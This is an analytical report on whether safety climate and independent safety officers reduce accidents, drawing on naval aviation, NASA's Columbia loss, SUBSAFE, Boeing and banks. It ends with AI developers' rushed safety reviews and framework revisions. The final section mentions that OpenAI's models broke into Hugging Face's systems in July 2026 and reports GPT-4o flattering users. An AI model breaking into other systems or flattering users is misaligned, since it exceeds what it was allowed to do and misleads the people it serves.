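In those studies, injuries usually went with a worse climate afterwards. But Desai, Roberts and Ciavarelli (2006), in *Relationship between safety climate and recent accidents*, found the opposite in US Navy flight squadrons. They compared 6,361 survey responses from 147 squadrons with the squadrons' accidents over roughly the previous two years. Minor and moderately severe accidents were followed by better climate scores, and major accidents made no difference. Commanders may have invested more in safety after an accident, or squadron members may have defended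 their unit by blaming the accident on something else. Past accidents can therefore push climate scores either up or down, so researchers who ignore them cannot be sure of the direction of the resulting bias.

Surveying people before the accidents happen rules out this problem, but the danger of the work itself could still affect both the survey answers and the injuries. A roofing crew will probably have more injuries next year than an accounts department, and may well rate its managers lower on safety now. If so, the survey would predict the injuries even if the managers had nothing to do with them. Some questionnaires make this worse by asking workers how dangerous their job is and counting the answer as part of the safety climate. Beus and colleagues found that questionnaires with irrelevant questions like this tended to produce stronger links between injuries and later climate.

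A shared cause can also be subtler, such as workload. The Navy's crews in Japan had too many missions and too little time to train, which could easily have lowered their opinion of their leaders and made collisions more likely. *How is safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) groups the influences on climate into features of the job and organisation, interactions between people, and personality, so a climate score reflects more than leadership. A simple correlation between climate and injuries does not account for these other influences, but researchers could remove some of them by comparing groups with similar work, schedules and accident histories.

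### What a correlation of −0.24 means in practice

A correlation of −0.24, when squared, means that the measured climate can account for about 6% of the variation between groups in later injuries, and the rest comes from something else.

The link is less trivial than the figure of 6% makes it sound. If climate scores and injury rates both follow a bell curve, about 58 of every 100 groups in the worse half for climate would have above-average injury rates, compared with 42 of every 100 in the better half. That difference is too small to predict which group will have an accident, but it would matter to someone responsible for hundreds of groups.

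The difference in injury rates between workplaces with good and bad safety climates depends on how much injury rates vary overall. For example, the average workplace in an industry might have 10 injuries per 100 workers a year, with about two-thirds of workplaces having between 5 and 15. With a correlation of −0.24, the quarter of workplaces with the worst climates would average about 11.5 injuries, about a third more than the 8.5 or so in the quarter with the best. With the correlation of −0.42 that Christian and colleagues found for recorded accidents, the worst quarter would have about three-quarters more injuries than the best.

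Workplaces may differ widely from these averages. Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation between safety climate and later injuries could be anywhere from −0.65 to 0.18, depending on the workplace. A poor climate may be a serious warning in some workplaces but useless for predicting next year's injuries in others.

Climate scores also go out of date. The longer researchers counted injuries after a survey, the weaker the link between scores and injuries became. They counted for about nine months on average. This is a problem for anyone trying to prevent disasters, because a disaster may take decades to happen, and by then the organisation may have different leaders, staff and equipment.

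The evidence is also thinner for serious harm. Of the studies that measured climate before the injuries occurred, only two counted just injuries that needed more than basic first aid. Together they covered 50 groups and found a correlation of −0.08, against −0.24 in studies that included minor injuries. Fifty groups are too few to show that the difference is real, so a link with serious injuries remains possible. But these meta-analyses are weak evidence that a poor climate causes major accidents, because they mostly cover cuts, falls and sprains.

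### Surveys and crashes in naval aviation

The US Navy began surveying its flight squadrons after a crash that resembled Holland's. In 1996 the pilot of an F-14 fighter attempted a dangerously steep take-off from an airport in Tennessee while relatives watched. The pilot became disoriented in low cloud and crashed into a residential area, killing both crew members and several civilians. Ciavarelli (2008) recalls in *Culture Counts* that investigators blamed commanders for failing to manage a pilot they knew took unnecessary risks. Ciavarelli served on the panel that studied the Navy's accidents afterwards, and helped develop similar surveys for aircrew and maintenance staff.

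Naval aviation is unusually good for testing these surveys because it has enough serious accidents to count. From 2000 to 2009 it had 1.5 major accidents per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 0.2 accidents in US commercial aviation. The Navy also classifies accidents by fixed criteria, such as the cost of the damage, so a squadron commander has little room to classify a serious accident as a minor one.

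Ciavarelli reports that units in the lowest quarter on the maintenance survey had 94 accidents in 24 months, compared with 49 in what appears to be the highest quarter. A difference this large is very unlikely to be chance if the two sets of units flew similar hours, but Ciavarelli does not give flight hours or say whether the surveys came before the accidents. Units that fly more will generally have more accidents, and their mechanics, if overworked, may also give their commanders lower marks. Ciavarelli also founded a company to bring this work to civilian customers, which is another reason to want independent confirmation.

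O'Connor, Buttrey and colleagues (2011) ran a more careful test in *An Assessment of the Relationship Between Safety Climate and Mishap Risk*, using answers to the aircrew survey to predict later accidents. The Navy had collected 110,014 responses over eight years, but many people seemed to have rushed through the 61 questions. The researchers kept 23,442 responses from people who had taken long enough to give considered answers, and 12 questions on which the answers varied enough to be useful. They thought this gave them a strong chance of finding a clear link if there was one.

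Only three of the 12 survey questions helped to predict accidents, and the researchers said even those three had limited value. In lower-risk squadrons, crews agreed more strongly that their command closely monitored whether people were qualified to fly, and that safety was part of every flight operation. Both results fit the theory that leaders' priorities matter, but with 12 questions, one or two could have appeared useful by chance.

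The difference of 94 accidents against 49 in Ciavarelli's comparison of the worst and best quarters is compatible with the weak results from O'Connor and colleagues. Most squadrons go through most years without a major accident, even if their risk is twice the average, so a survey can identify a riskier set of squadrons and still be nearly useless for predicting which one will crash. However, the study by O'Connor and colleagues is the stronger of the two, and it gives less reason for confidence that safety climate predicts accidents.

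Strangely, O'Connor and colleagues responded to their result by advising other researchers to check climate surveys against people's own reports of their attitudes and behaviour rather than against accidents. Surveys would probably look more successful this way, but partly because the same people would supply both sets of answers. A safety manager should want to know if a questionnaire predicts answers to another questionnaire but does not predict accidents.

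Nuclear accidents are more like the large accidents that people fear from AI developers, but they are so rare that researchers have to use substitutes, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns and inspectors' findings. In 2014 Stephanie Morrow and colleagues compared such measures with survey answers from 2,876 people at nearly all US nuclear plants. Plants with better survey scores tended to do better on some of the measures at around the same time, but the evidence that the scores predicted later performance was less clear. Even a strong result would not have shown whether plants with fewer unplanned shutdowns were also less likely to have a meltdown.

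### Injuries that never reach the records

Accident records are poor too, though researchers prefer them to workers' memories. Beus and colleagues cite a GAO audit which suggested that workers leave up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses unreported. Some fear discipline, and others would lose a bonus for an injury-free month. Both reasons are more likely to deter reporting in a workplace with a bad safety climate.

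In a study published in 2008, the psychologist Tahira Probst and colleagues measured how many injuries companies left out of their official logs at a large construction site in the north-western United States. They surveyed 1,390 employees of 38 contractors about safety climate and compared each company's log with medical claims from the insurance scheme that covered the whole site. The companies logged 3.11 injuries per 100 workers over the year and left out another 10.90 that they should have logged. Companies with a poor safety climate left out 81% of the injuries that belonged in the log, compared with 47% for those with a good climate.

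Two builders could each log three injuries per 100 workers and have very different true rates. If the one with a good safety climate leaves out 47% of its injuries and the one with a poor climate leaves out 81%, their true rates are about 5.7 and nearly 16 per 100. Anyone who relied on the logs would conclude that climate made no difference, although workers at the second builder were hurt almost three times as often.

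Under-reporting therefore tends to make climate look less important than it is, whereas publication bias and shared causes tend to make it look more important. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out. They probably cancel least in the naval studies, because a destroyed aircraft is hard to leave unreported. Something other than under-reporting explains the weak link in those studies. Serious accidents may be rare, or climate may have little to do with them.

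Reported injuries can also mislead a company that is trying to improve. If its managers stop punishing people who report injuries, staff will probably report more of them, and the reported rate may rise while the workplace gets safer. The managers would have to stick with the change for a year or two while their figures got worse.

### Changing what supervisors do

The best way to find out whether leaders' behavior affects accidents is to change how some leaders behave and leave others alone. Zohar did this in a field experiment, published in 2002, with heavy-equipment maintenance workers. Researchers regularly asked workers about recent conversations with their supervisors, and each week told the supervisors how often they had talked about safety. Managers above the supervisors got the same figures and used them to make clear that safety had priority over competing goals such as speed.

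These supervisors began to talk about safety more often. Their workers then had fewer minor injuries, wore earplugs more often and gave the safety climate higher scores, and these improvements lasted after the weekly feedback stopped. This is much stronger evidence than a survey because the control groups continued doing similar work while their supervisors did not talk about safety more often.

The experiment was still a small study of minor injuries, listed by Christian and colleagues as covering 33 work groups, all in equipment maintenance. A supervisor who asks about earplugs and loose tools every day can plausibly prevent cut hands, but perhaps not an explosion. The experiment supports the claim that supervisors' everyday priorities affect accidents their own workers can avoid. Those priorities probably have some effect on larger accidents too, but the size of that effect is unknown.

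Larger programmes have usually produced weaker evidence. Some hospitals have trained their staff in the habits of high-reliability organisations and then reported a large fall in serious harm to patients. Such a fall is hard to interpret without similar hospitals for comparison. A hospital may start a safety programme after an unusually bad year, and the following year would probably have been better anyway. Hospitals also often bring in new equipment, software or staffing rules at the same time.

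Safety programmes also do not always improve the safety climate. *Leadership and Safety Climate in High-Risk Military Organizations*, a dissertation on the Navy's F/A-18 fighter squadrons based on 20,000 survey responses, found little correlation between the methods in the Navy's accident reduction strategy and improvement in climate. Certain qualities in leaders were associated with better climate scores.

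*Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (2004) reports a statistical link between safety climate scores and what workers actually did. But it also concludes that the usual explanation of how a better climate prevents accidents, by changing workers' behaviour, is less clear-cut than people commonly assume.

### Tolerance of shortcuts on its own

After these corrections, leaders probably do influence how often their workers suffer minor injuries, and better leadership would probably prevent some of them. Zohar's experiment suggests a real effect, and the link between climate and later injuries appears across many workplaces. A poor climate is probably associated with about a third more injuries, and perhaps much more than that where workers hide them. Dangerous jobs and heavy workloads account for part of that difference. For major accidents, the statistics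 are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a substantial one.

The effect of tolerating shortcuts is even harder to assess, because none of these studies separates it from the effects of other management habits. A manager who stops people skipping checks probably also repairs equipment promptly, trains new staff and listens to complaints. If that manager's group has fewer accidents, any of these habits could be the reason.

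The closest measure to leaders' tolerance of shortcuts in the meta-analyses is workers' rating of how committed their managers are to safety. Beus and colleagues found a correlation of −0.30 between this rating and later injuries, and it was the only part of safety climate whose link with later injuries was consistent across workplaces. This appears to support the idea that staff watch their leaders and act accordingly. But workers' ratings of managers' safety practices had a correlation of only −0.09, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. If what leaders do matters more than what they say, ratings of practices should have predicted injuries at least as well as ratings of commitment. Beus and colleagues often had to rely on the original studies' labels for these measures, so the discrepancy may only reflect inconsistent naming.

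The research on passive leaders and on leaders who monitor and correct their staff fits the theory better. Leaders who do nothing until a mistake arises presumably let shortcuts pass. However, passive leaders may also neglect training and staffing, and a leader who openly praises people for beating the schedule tolerates shortcuts without being passive.

The naval aircrew survey came closest to measuring tolerance of shortcuts directly. One of the three items that helped to predict accidents was the statement that aviators who persistently broke flight rules would seriously jeopardise their careers. Crews in higher-risk squadrons agreed with it more strongly than crews in safer ones, the opposite of what the simplest version of the theory predicts. O'Connor and colleagues took this as a sign that blame and punishment do not help to promote safety.

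That may be right, since people who fear for their careers have reason to hide mistakes. But a squadron with many reckless pilots may have to threaten them more often, and the recklessness would then explain both the threats and the accidents. None of the 12 questions in the analysis was about how often people broke the rules, so the researchers could not tell which explanation was right. The result may also be due to chance.

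Even if the finding is sound, it is about punishment, and a leader can refuse to tolerate a shortcut without ruining anyone's career. The site commander at Roswell grounded a pilot for a steep, low turn as soon as he saw it. The manager at the chemical plant could make the crew finish the four-hour pressure test, accept the late restart and then ask why the repairs had run over. To find out whether responses like these prevent accidents, researchers would have to record how supervisors respond to shortcuts they see, then count accidents for several years in otherwise similar groups.

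## What gives safety officers authority, and whether it reduces losses

A safety officer at the chemical plant would be the obvious person to object when the crew cuts its pressure test short. The officer's authority determines whether the objection changes anything. That authority consists of several separate powers and protections. A company can grant some without the others, so an officer with an important title may still be easy to ignore.

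### What authority consists of

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists four things that any controller needs, whether human or automatic: a goal, the power to affect the system, a way of observing it, and a sound model of how it behaves. Unlike an automatic controller, a safety officer can also be swayed by a boss, by concern for their salary, or by colleagues who want the work finished. The organisation therefore has to protect the officer's judgement as well as provide the means to act on it.

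| Component | What it gives the safety officer | What tends to happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | A boss who is not responsible for output | The manager whose schedule is at stake decides whether the objection goes any further |
| Separate budget | Staff, time and tests that production managers cannot cut | The officer has to rely on production's own analysis |
| Access to information | A direct view of the work, including test results and near misses | The officer hears about a problem after the decision, or never |
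| Stop authority | The power to halt the work first and argue afterwards | The officer has to prove the danger while the work continues |
| Limits on overruling | A senior person who must overrule in writing and give reasons | A middle manager overrules in conversation, and nobody remembers |
| Rank and pay | Enough standing to argue with the heads of production | Able people avoid the job, and executives leave the officer out of meetings |
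| Protection from retaliation | A career that survives an unwelcome decision | The officer objects only when sure of winning |

One missing component can make the others useless. Suppose the plant's safety officer may halt any restart but learns about pressure tests only from the crew's log. If the crew cuts a test short after an hour and writes "test completed", the officer sees no reason to halt the restart. A direct feed from the pressure gauge would reveal the short test, but the officer might still hesitate to act if the plant manager writes the officer's annual review.

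A safety officer's rank often reflects how seriously the company takes the job. According to the National Academies, safety officers at airlines and manufacturers with a bureaucratic approach to safety mostly collect statistics and write standard procedures, with few checks on whether anyone uses them. In companies with a more mature approach, the safety director has high status and advises top management.

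Someone also has to be able to overrule the safety officer, who will sometimes be wrong and could otherwise keep the plant closed for good. It matters who that person is, because a senior manager who has to overrule in writing has something to lose if the officer turns out to be right. The record also lets others check later how often overruled officers were right.

### Columbia and the safety staff who depended on the shuttle programme

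On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, killing its crew of seven. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to see the damage as something to repair after landing, much as they had accepted damaged O-rings before the loss of Challenger.

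The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that safety staff were largely silent in the groups that dealt with the foam strike during the flight, although NASA officials had told the Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. It blamed the silence mainly on the safety staff's lack of resources and expertise independent of the shuttle programme.

After the Challenger accident, a presidential commission told NASA to create an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but gave its head no direct authority over safety work elsewhere in the agency. Safety staff at the space centres still got most of their money from the programmes they checked, and a programme could decide how much safety work to buy. Congress's auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990, and NASA had not changed it by 2003. The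 manager of the shuttle programme, who was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety, had one person on the programme's safety staff.

One official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles at once across the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters. Before each launch he ran a safety review for headquarters while also advising the programme's manager on safety, so he had to give an independent assessment of his own work.

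During Columbia's flight, a team of engineers asked for pictures of the wing. Managers refused, so the team had to prove the damage was dangerous without the pictures that could have shown it. The team's findings took 40 minutes to present at one briefing but got only three minutes at the mission managers' meeting. E-mails from other worried engineers never reached that meeting. A safety officer with a separate budget and enough authority could have ordered the pictures, or tested a wing panel years earlier. When the Board fired foam at a panel after the accident, the foam made a hole about 16 inches wide.

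The shuttle programme also controlled the waivers to its own requirements. It listed 4,222 hazards as critical, meaning that a failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of these had waivers. More than 36% of the waivers had gone ten years without a review. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule, to take over the requirements and all waivers. It also wanted the headquarters safety office to directly command the shuttle's safety staff. SpaceNews reported that Harold Gehman, who led the Board, told a House hearing he did not want to rely on top managers to step in once cost and schedule pressures returned.

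The Board's diagnosis is persuasive, but NASA flew 87 successful missions with roughly this structure between Challenger and Columbia. Independent safety officers might also have accepted the foam damage after years of watching shuttles land safely with it. In Dobbe's terms, the safety staff lacked both a sound model of the danger and the power to act on one, and a new reporting line would have given them only the power.

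By 2006 NASA's safety chief had enough authority to object openly to a launch, though he could still be overruled. That June Bryan O'Connor, who held the post, and Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on its tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Both put their objections on record but did not fight the decision, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery landed safely, which is only weak evidence that Griffin was right, but the disagreement had reached the top of the agency.

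### How the US Navy divides power over its submarines

The Board presented two US Navy programmes as better models. NASA was already studying them and had finished its *NNBE Interim Report* (2002), on submarine safety, six weeks before Columbia broke up.

The first programme, SUBSAFE, began in 1963, two months after the submarine Thresher sank with 129 people on board. It covers the parts that keep water out of a submarine and those that bring the submarine to the surface in an emergency. The Navy divides the decisions among three groups. The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule. A technical authority sets the safety requirements and decides whether to waive any of them. A separate organisation checks whether the submarine meets the requirements.

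Suppose a shipyard cannot find the inspection record for a welded pipe on a submarine due to sail on Friday. An ordinary project manager might decide that the weld is probably fine. Under SUBSAFE, the programme manager may pay for a new inspection or delay the submarine, but may relax the requirement only if both the technical authority and the organisation that checks compliance approve, and neither of them has to answer to the fleet for delays.

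The second programme, Naval Reactors, is responsible for the Navy's nuclear reactors from design to disposal. The technical authority is itself responsible for safety, and its engineers set the limits within which the fleet operates. The director serves for at least eight years, longer than most people who might want a favour stay in their posts. Leaders ask for minority opinions, and if nobody offers one, management has to do the critical examination itself.

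By 2003 the US Navy had run its reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. This record is not conclusive, because reactor accidents are rare everywhere. The world's commercial power reactors had by then run for about 11,000 reactor-years with two well-known accidents, at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. At that rate, a fleet would have about a 37% chance of running for 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. The Soviet navy is a better comparison, because it also ran reactors in submarines and had serious accidents with them in 1961, 1968 and 1985. But the two navies differed in their reactor designs, shipyards and training as well as in who had authority over safety.

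SUBSAFE has a more impressive record. The Navy counts 16 submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Submarines improved in many other ways over the century, so SUBSAFE cannot explain the whole drop, but a drop this large is unlikely to be luck. The programme also does not certify navigation, and two US submarines hit undersea mountains, in 2005 and 2021.

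The Board also praised the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently verifies rockets for the US Air Force and has no cost or schedule to protect. The Air Force's expendable rockets had a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. The Board credited Aerospace's checks with the difference, but the figures came from a briefing at an Aerospace forum. The Air Force may also have bought better-proven rockets or spent more on each launch.

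These organisations also had plenty of money. The Board noted that SUBSAFE was relatively immune to budget pressure, and Naval Reactors trains its people relentlessly. An organisation that gives its safety staff real authority probably takes safety seriously in other ways, so its good record cannot show how much the authority contributed.

### The Nimrod Review and Britain's military regulator

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate, and he published the Nimrod Review in October 2009.

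A few years before the fire, the Ministry of Defence had commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod, a document that identifies an aircraft's hazards and sets out the argument that it is safe to fly. BAE Systems, the contractor, left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, a second company, was the independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found it lax and too compliant, so its formal independence did little to improve the review. The ministry's project team accepted the work. Nearly everyone involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years.

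Haddon-Cave also blamed years of reorganisation and cost-cutting. The ministry had told its logistics organisation to cut costs by a fifth, and the head of the Nimrod project team was responsible for both the budget and airworthiness. A former senior officer told the review that officers who wanted to get ahead had to manage airworthiness well in the 1990s, but their budgets by 2004.

In 2010 Britain created the Military Aviation Authority to regulate and audit military flying. The authority is independent of the people who operate and buy aircraft, but it is part of the Ministry of Defence and so is not independent of the ministers who pay for them. Britain also made named senior commanders, called duty holders, personally responsible for the safety of the aircraft they operate. Serious accidents to British military aircraft are so rare that comparing the number before and after 2010 can't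 show how much the new authority has helped.

### Boeing's inspectors, who work for the regulator and are paid by Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, does not have enough staff to check every new aircraft itself, so it delegates much of the work to manufacturers' employees. More than 1,000 people on Boeing's payroll inspect aircraft, witness tests and approve designs on the FAA's behalf.

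In 2016, while Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, an internal review found that about a third of these delegated staff were concerned about interference, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). Two MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA later alleged that staff in two delegated units had reported to unapproved managers between November 2017 and July 2019, and that other Boeing managers had put undue pressure on delegated staff. In a 2021 survey of 32 workers, some inspectors also told the FAA that managers went "shopping" for a cooperative inspector, The Tico Times reported. The survey was small, but an inspector's power to refuse clearly has little effect if the manager can ask a different inspector.

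An expert panel that Congress ordered after the crashes published its findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. Boeing had reorganised the unit by then, and the panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But Boeing's managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings used to decide whom to furlough. Some engineers officially had new supervisors but still answered to their old ones. Supervisors who controlled an engineer's pay and career also took part in the annual audit of that engineer's work for the FAA.

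The regulator also contributed to the problem. FAA staff told the panel that FAA managers had in some cases made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the delegated staff and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either. The panel calculated that product safety made up about 4% of Boeing executives' annual incentive award for 2022.

In September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one case, a Boeing employee pressed a member of the delegated unit to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, although the member had found that the aircraft did not meet the standards. This happened years after the reorganisation began and while the expert panel was working.

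In a Boeing survey in May 2024, only 47% of respondents answered favourably to a statement that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2024). Boeing's *Employee pride rebounds with more work to do* (2026) reports improvement in some areas of a newer survey, with work left to do in others. Neither survey measures accidents. The findings about pressure establish that employees can have a regulator's legal authority and still have good reason to fear using it, but they do not establish that pressure caused the MAX crashes.

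### Safety officers without time for safety

A safety officer may have enough rank and protection but be too busy to use them. GAO's *National Guard Helicopters* (2023) covers Army and Air National Guard helicopter units, whose accidents killed 28 people in the ten years to September 2021. Their safety officers are supposed to brief crews, watch for hazards and record accidents, but the role is typically part-time and the officers are also pilots.

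The officers told GAO that they spent almost all their weekday duty time on flying and found some time for safety on training weekends. This left them little time to analyse hazards or check the quality of accident reports. "They will not let you just be the safety guy," one interviewee said. Neither the Army nor the Air National Guard had analysed whether full-time safety officers would make a difference.

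The Army National Guard relied on overworked, part-time safety officers, yet over ten years it had 0.9 of the most serious helicopter accidents per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 1.7 in the active Army. Overworked safety officers can therefore coexist with a relatively low accident rate. The figures do not show that part-time officers are good enough, because the two forces differ in their missions and pilots, and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) did not compare their safety staffing. The Army has agreed to study how many safety staff it needs and is expected to finish in September 2028, according to GAO. The Air Force reported that all three Air National Guard helicopter units already had money for full-time safety staff.

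### What bank losses add

Banks provide better statistics because there are many of them and they often lose money. A chief risk officer is roughly a bank's version of a safety officer, meant to limit dangerous bets that others make for profit.

In 2013 the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli published a study that scored large US bank holding companies, which own banks, on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score depended on whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. During the financial crisis of 2007–2008, companies that had scored higher beforehand had fewer bad loans and lower tail risk, measured as how far a company's shares fell, on average, on the worst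 5% of trading days in a year. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score in one year also went with lower tail risk in the next.

Daniel Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found in a 2012 study that, during the financial crisis, US banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and profitability than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Conventional measures of good governance, such as board independence, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse performance.

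Both studies fit the theory, but cautious banks may also be more likely to choose strong risk officers. If a bank's directors distrust risky mortgages, they may hire a powerful risk officer and also tell the lending department to avoid such mortgages. The bank would then do well in a crisis even if the risk officer did nothing. The opposite bias is also possible, since a dangerous bank may appoint a strong risk officer after a bad scare. Ellul and Yerramilli dealt with part of this problem by using earlier scores and comparing each company with itself over time, but that does not help if new directors change both the risk officer's status and the lending policy.

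Bank losses are also an imperfect stand-in for accidents. A bank makes money by taking risks, so its risk officer has to judge how much risk is too much, whereas a safety defect such as a cracked weld has no return to weigh against the danger. Share prices can fall because investors panic, not only because a bank was reckless. A bank's shareholders bear much of the loss, which gives directors a reason to listen to the risk officer, but an explosion at a chemical plant or an accident at an AI developer may mostly hurt people outside the company.

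Giving safety staff authority probably reduces losses. The bank studies and SUBSAFE's record suggest this, and the investigators of the Columbia and Nimrod accidents each found that safety checks had failed because they lacked real independence. But nobody has randomly given some safety officers more authority and compared accident rates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Does a separate department let managers disown safety?

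Some people think a separate safety department makes an organization less safe. If a chemical plant has a safety officer, the crew may stop worrying about pressure tests because they assume the officer will catch any mistake. The plant manager may concentrate on output and treat safety as somebody else's job. On this view, the people who run the work should be responsible for its safety, because they control the schedule, staffing and equipment.

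Paul O'Neill, who ran the aluminium company Alcoa in the 1990s, is the usual example in this argument. He held that safety should be a prerequisite rather than a priority, and the National Academies credit Alcoa with a remarkable record of safety and profit under his leadership. O'Neill expected the heads of Alcoa's businesses to tell him promptly about injuries and how they would prevent similar ones, so they could not leave safety to a separate department.

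Some evidence from banks also suggests that specialists can make other people careless. A 2017 study by the sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin looked at 157 large US banks over the same years as Ellul and Yerramilli, and found that banks which appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the new, risky kinds of derivatives. They suggested that traders policed themselves less once an expert was in charge of risk, and that the risk officers also wanted to maximise returns. This does not necessarily contradict Ellul and Yerramilli, who measured how powerful the risk officer was, because a weak risk officer may falsely reassure a bank without restraining it.

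But NASA also made its programme managers responsible for safety, as this argument recommends, and let them organise safety work as they saw fit. The shuttle's managers were also responsible for the budget and the launch schedule, and nobody independent had enough authority to tell them when they had made a bad trade-off between safety, cost and schedule.

Line managers and independent checkers do different jobs, so an organisation does not have to choose between them. A company's finance department is expected to keep accurate accounts even though an outside auditor checks them, and few people think a diligent department makes the auditor unnecessary. Line managers can prevent a hazard early by planning enough time for the work. An independent checker is most useful where the managers' judgement is least reliable, such as when they want to waive a requirement that is holding up a launch.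 Naval Reactors has engineers who are responsible for safety as part of their technical work, and Britain introduced its duty holders along with its independent regulator.

Andrew Hale and colleagues provided some evidence for this combination in 2010, when they evaluated 17 safety projects covering 29 Dutch companies. The more successful projects got shop-floor workers and line managers talking constructively, motivated the line managers, and improved how the company monitored its safety and learned from problems. The energy and creativity of top managers also distinguished the more successful projects, but the energy and creativity of the project's coordinator, a safety professional, mattered even more. So the best safety professionals seem to have worked largely through line managers. The study was small, and a coordinator's energy may partly have reflected the company's readiness to change.

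The chemical plant's manager would still be responsible for scheduling four hours for the pressure test and making sure the crew completes it. The safety officer would check the gauge's record instead of the crew's log, and could keep the unit shut if the record stopped after an hour. If the plant manager still wanted to restart, someone more senior would have to agree in writing.

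## Tolerated shortcuts at AI developers and the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026

The safety review before a launch is an AI developer's nearest equivalent to the four-hour pressure test. It can take weeks, and the rest of the company would rather not wait. Outsiders learn about shortcuts in these reviews mostly from leaks and the companies' own admissions, so other cases probably remain unknown. The earliest known cases date from several years before July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

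### Safety reviews before 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint safety board to review new models for major risks before their public release. In 2022 Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that used an early form of OpenAI's GPT-4, without first getting the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to The New York Times in June 2024. He belonged to a group of current and former employees who accused OpenAI of recklessness and secrecy, according to the NZ Herald's reprint of the article. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. It later confirmed that some search results had come from an early GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

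OpenAI employees told The Washington Post that they had to rush new tests for catastrophic risks to meet the May 2024 launch date that leaders had already chosen for GPT-4o. They said the company sent out invitations to the launch party before the tests began. An OpenAI spokesperson said the launch "didn't cut corners". Another representative admitted that the company had squeezed the review into one week and was rethinking its approach, according to techyes' *Openai safety concerns agi*, which reproduces coverage of the Post's story.

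In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their anger and bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it launched the update because its other tests looked good and users in a trial liked the new version. OpenAI admitted that this was the wrong call and promised that testers' impressions could block future launches even when test results were good.

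Only the test in India was strictly a shortcut, because Microsoft skipped a required review. OpenAI rushed its tests of GPT-4o but did carry them out, and in 2025 no rule required it to listen to uneasy testers. None of these decisions led to a disaster, so staff could easily have concluded that launch dates matter more than reviews and that putting them first does little harm, though nobody has measured whether they did.

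### When a developer can rewrite the rule

Holland could not change the B-52's bank limit, only break it, but an AI developer that finds its own safety framework too restrictive can publish a new version. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish and justify such changes within 30 days, but it does not prevent them from weakening their rules.

The best-known revision is to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023 the policy had included a promise to pause training more powerful models if the company could not first put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3, published in February 2026. It now commits to delaying development only in narrower circumstances, such as when it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

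Anthropic gave several reasons. If it paused alone, less careful companies would continue and set the pace of development, which might leave the world less safe. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, so it was unclear under the old rules when to stop. Some of the strictest safeguards, such as security against the best-equipped state hackers, were probably beyond any company acting alone, and governments had been slower to act than Anthropic had hoped. Anthropic replaced the promise with commitments to publish safety goals and regular risk reports, and to have outsiders review some of the reports. It also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

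Critics replied that a promise to pause is only useful when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic knew in 2023 that competitors would carry on, so dropping the promise for that reason suggests that it was never much of a constraint. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had seen a draft of the new policy and told TIME he worried about danger rising gradually without any single moment that sets off an alarm.

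The revision does fairly well when judged as a managed exception. Anthropic announced it and gave its reasons, which is much better than keeping the old promise on paper and ignoring it. But the change has no end date, and the policy's own rules required approval only from Anthropic's board. Some of Anthropic's reasons suggest that the old rule was mistaken, since nobody can enforce a threshold they cannot measure. The argument about competitors, however, would justify dropping almost any burdensome rule.

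OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a similar provision since April 2025. It allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully increase. Such provisions could lead companies to loosen their rules in response to one another.

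A perfect record of following a framework is weak evidence of a good safety culture, because the developer may have loosened the rules before they became burdensome.

### The decisions before the Hugging Face breach

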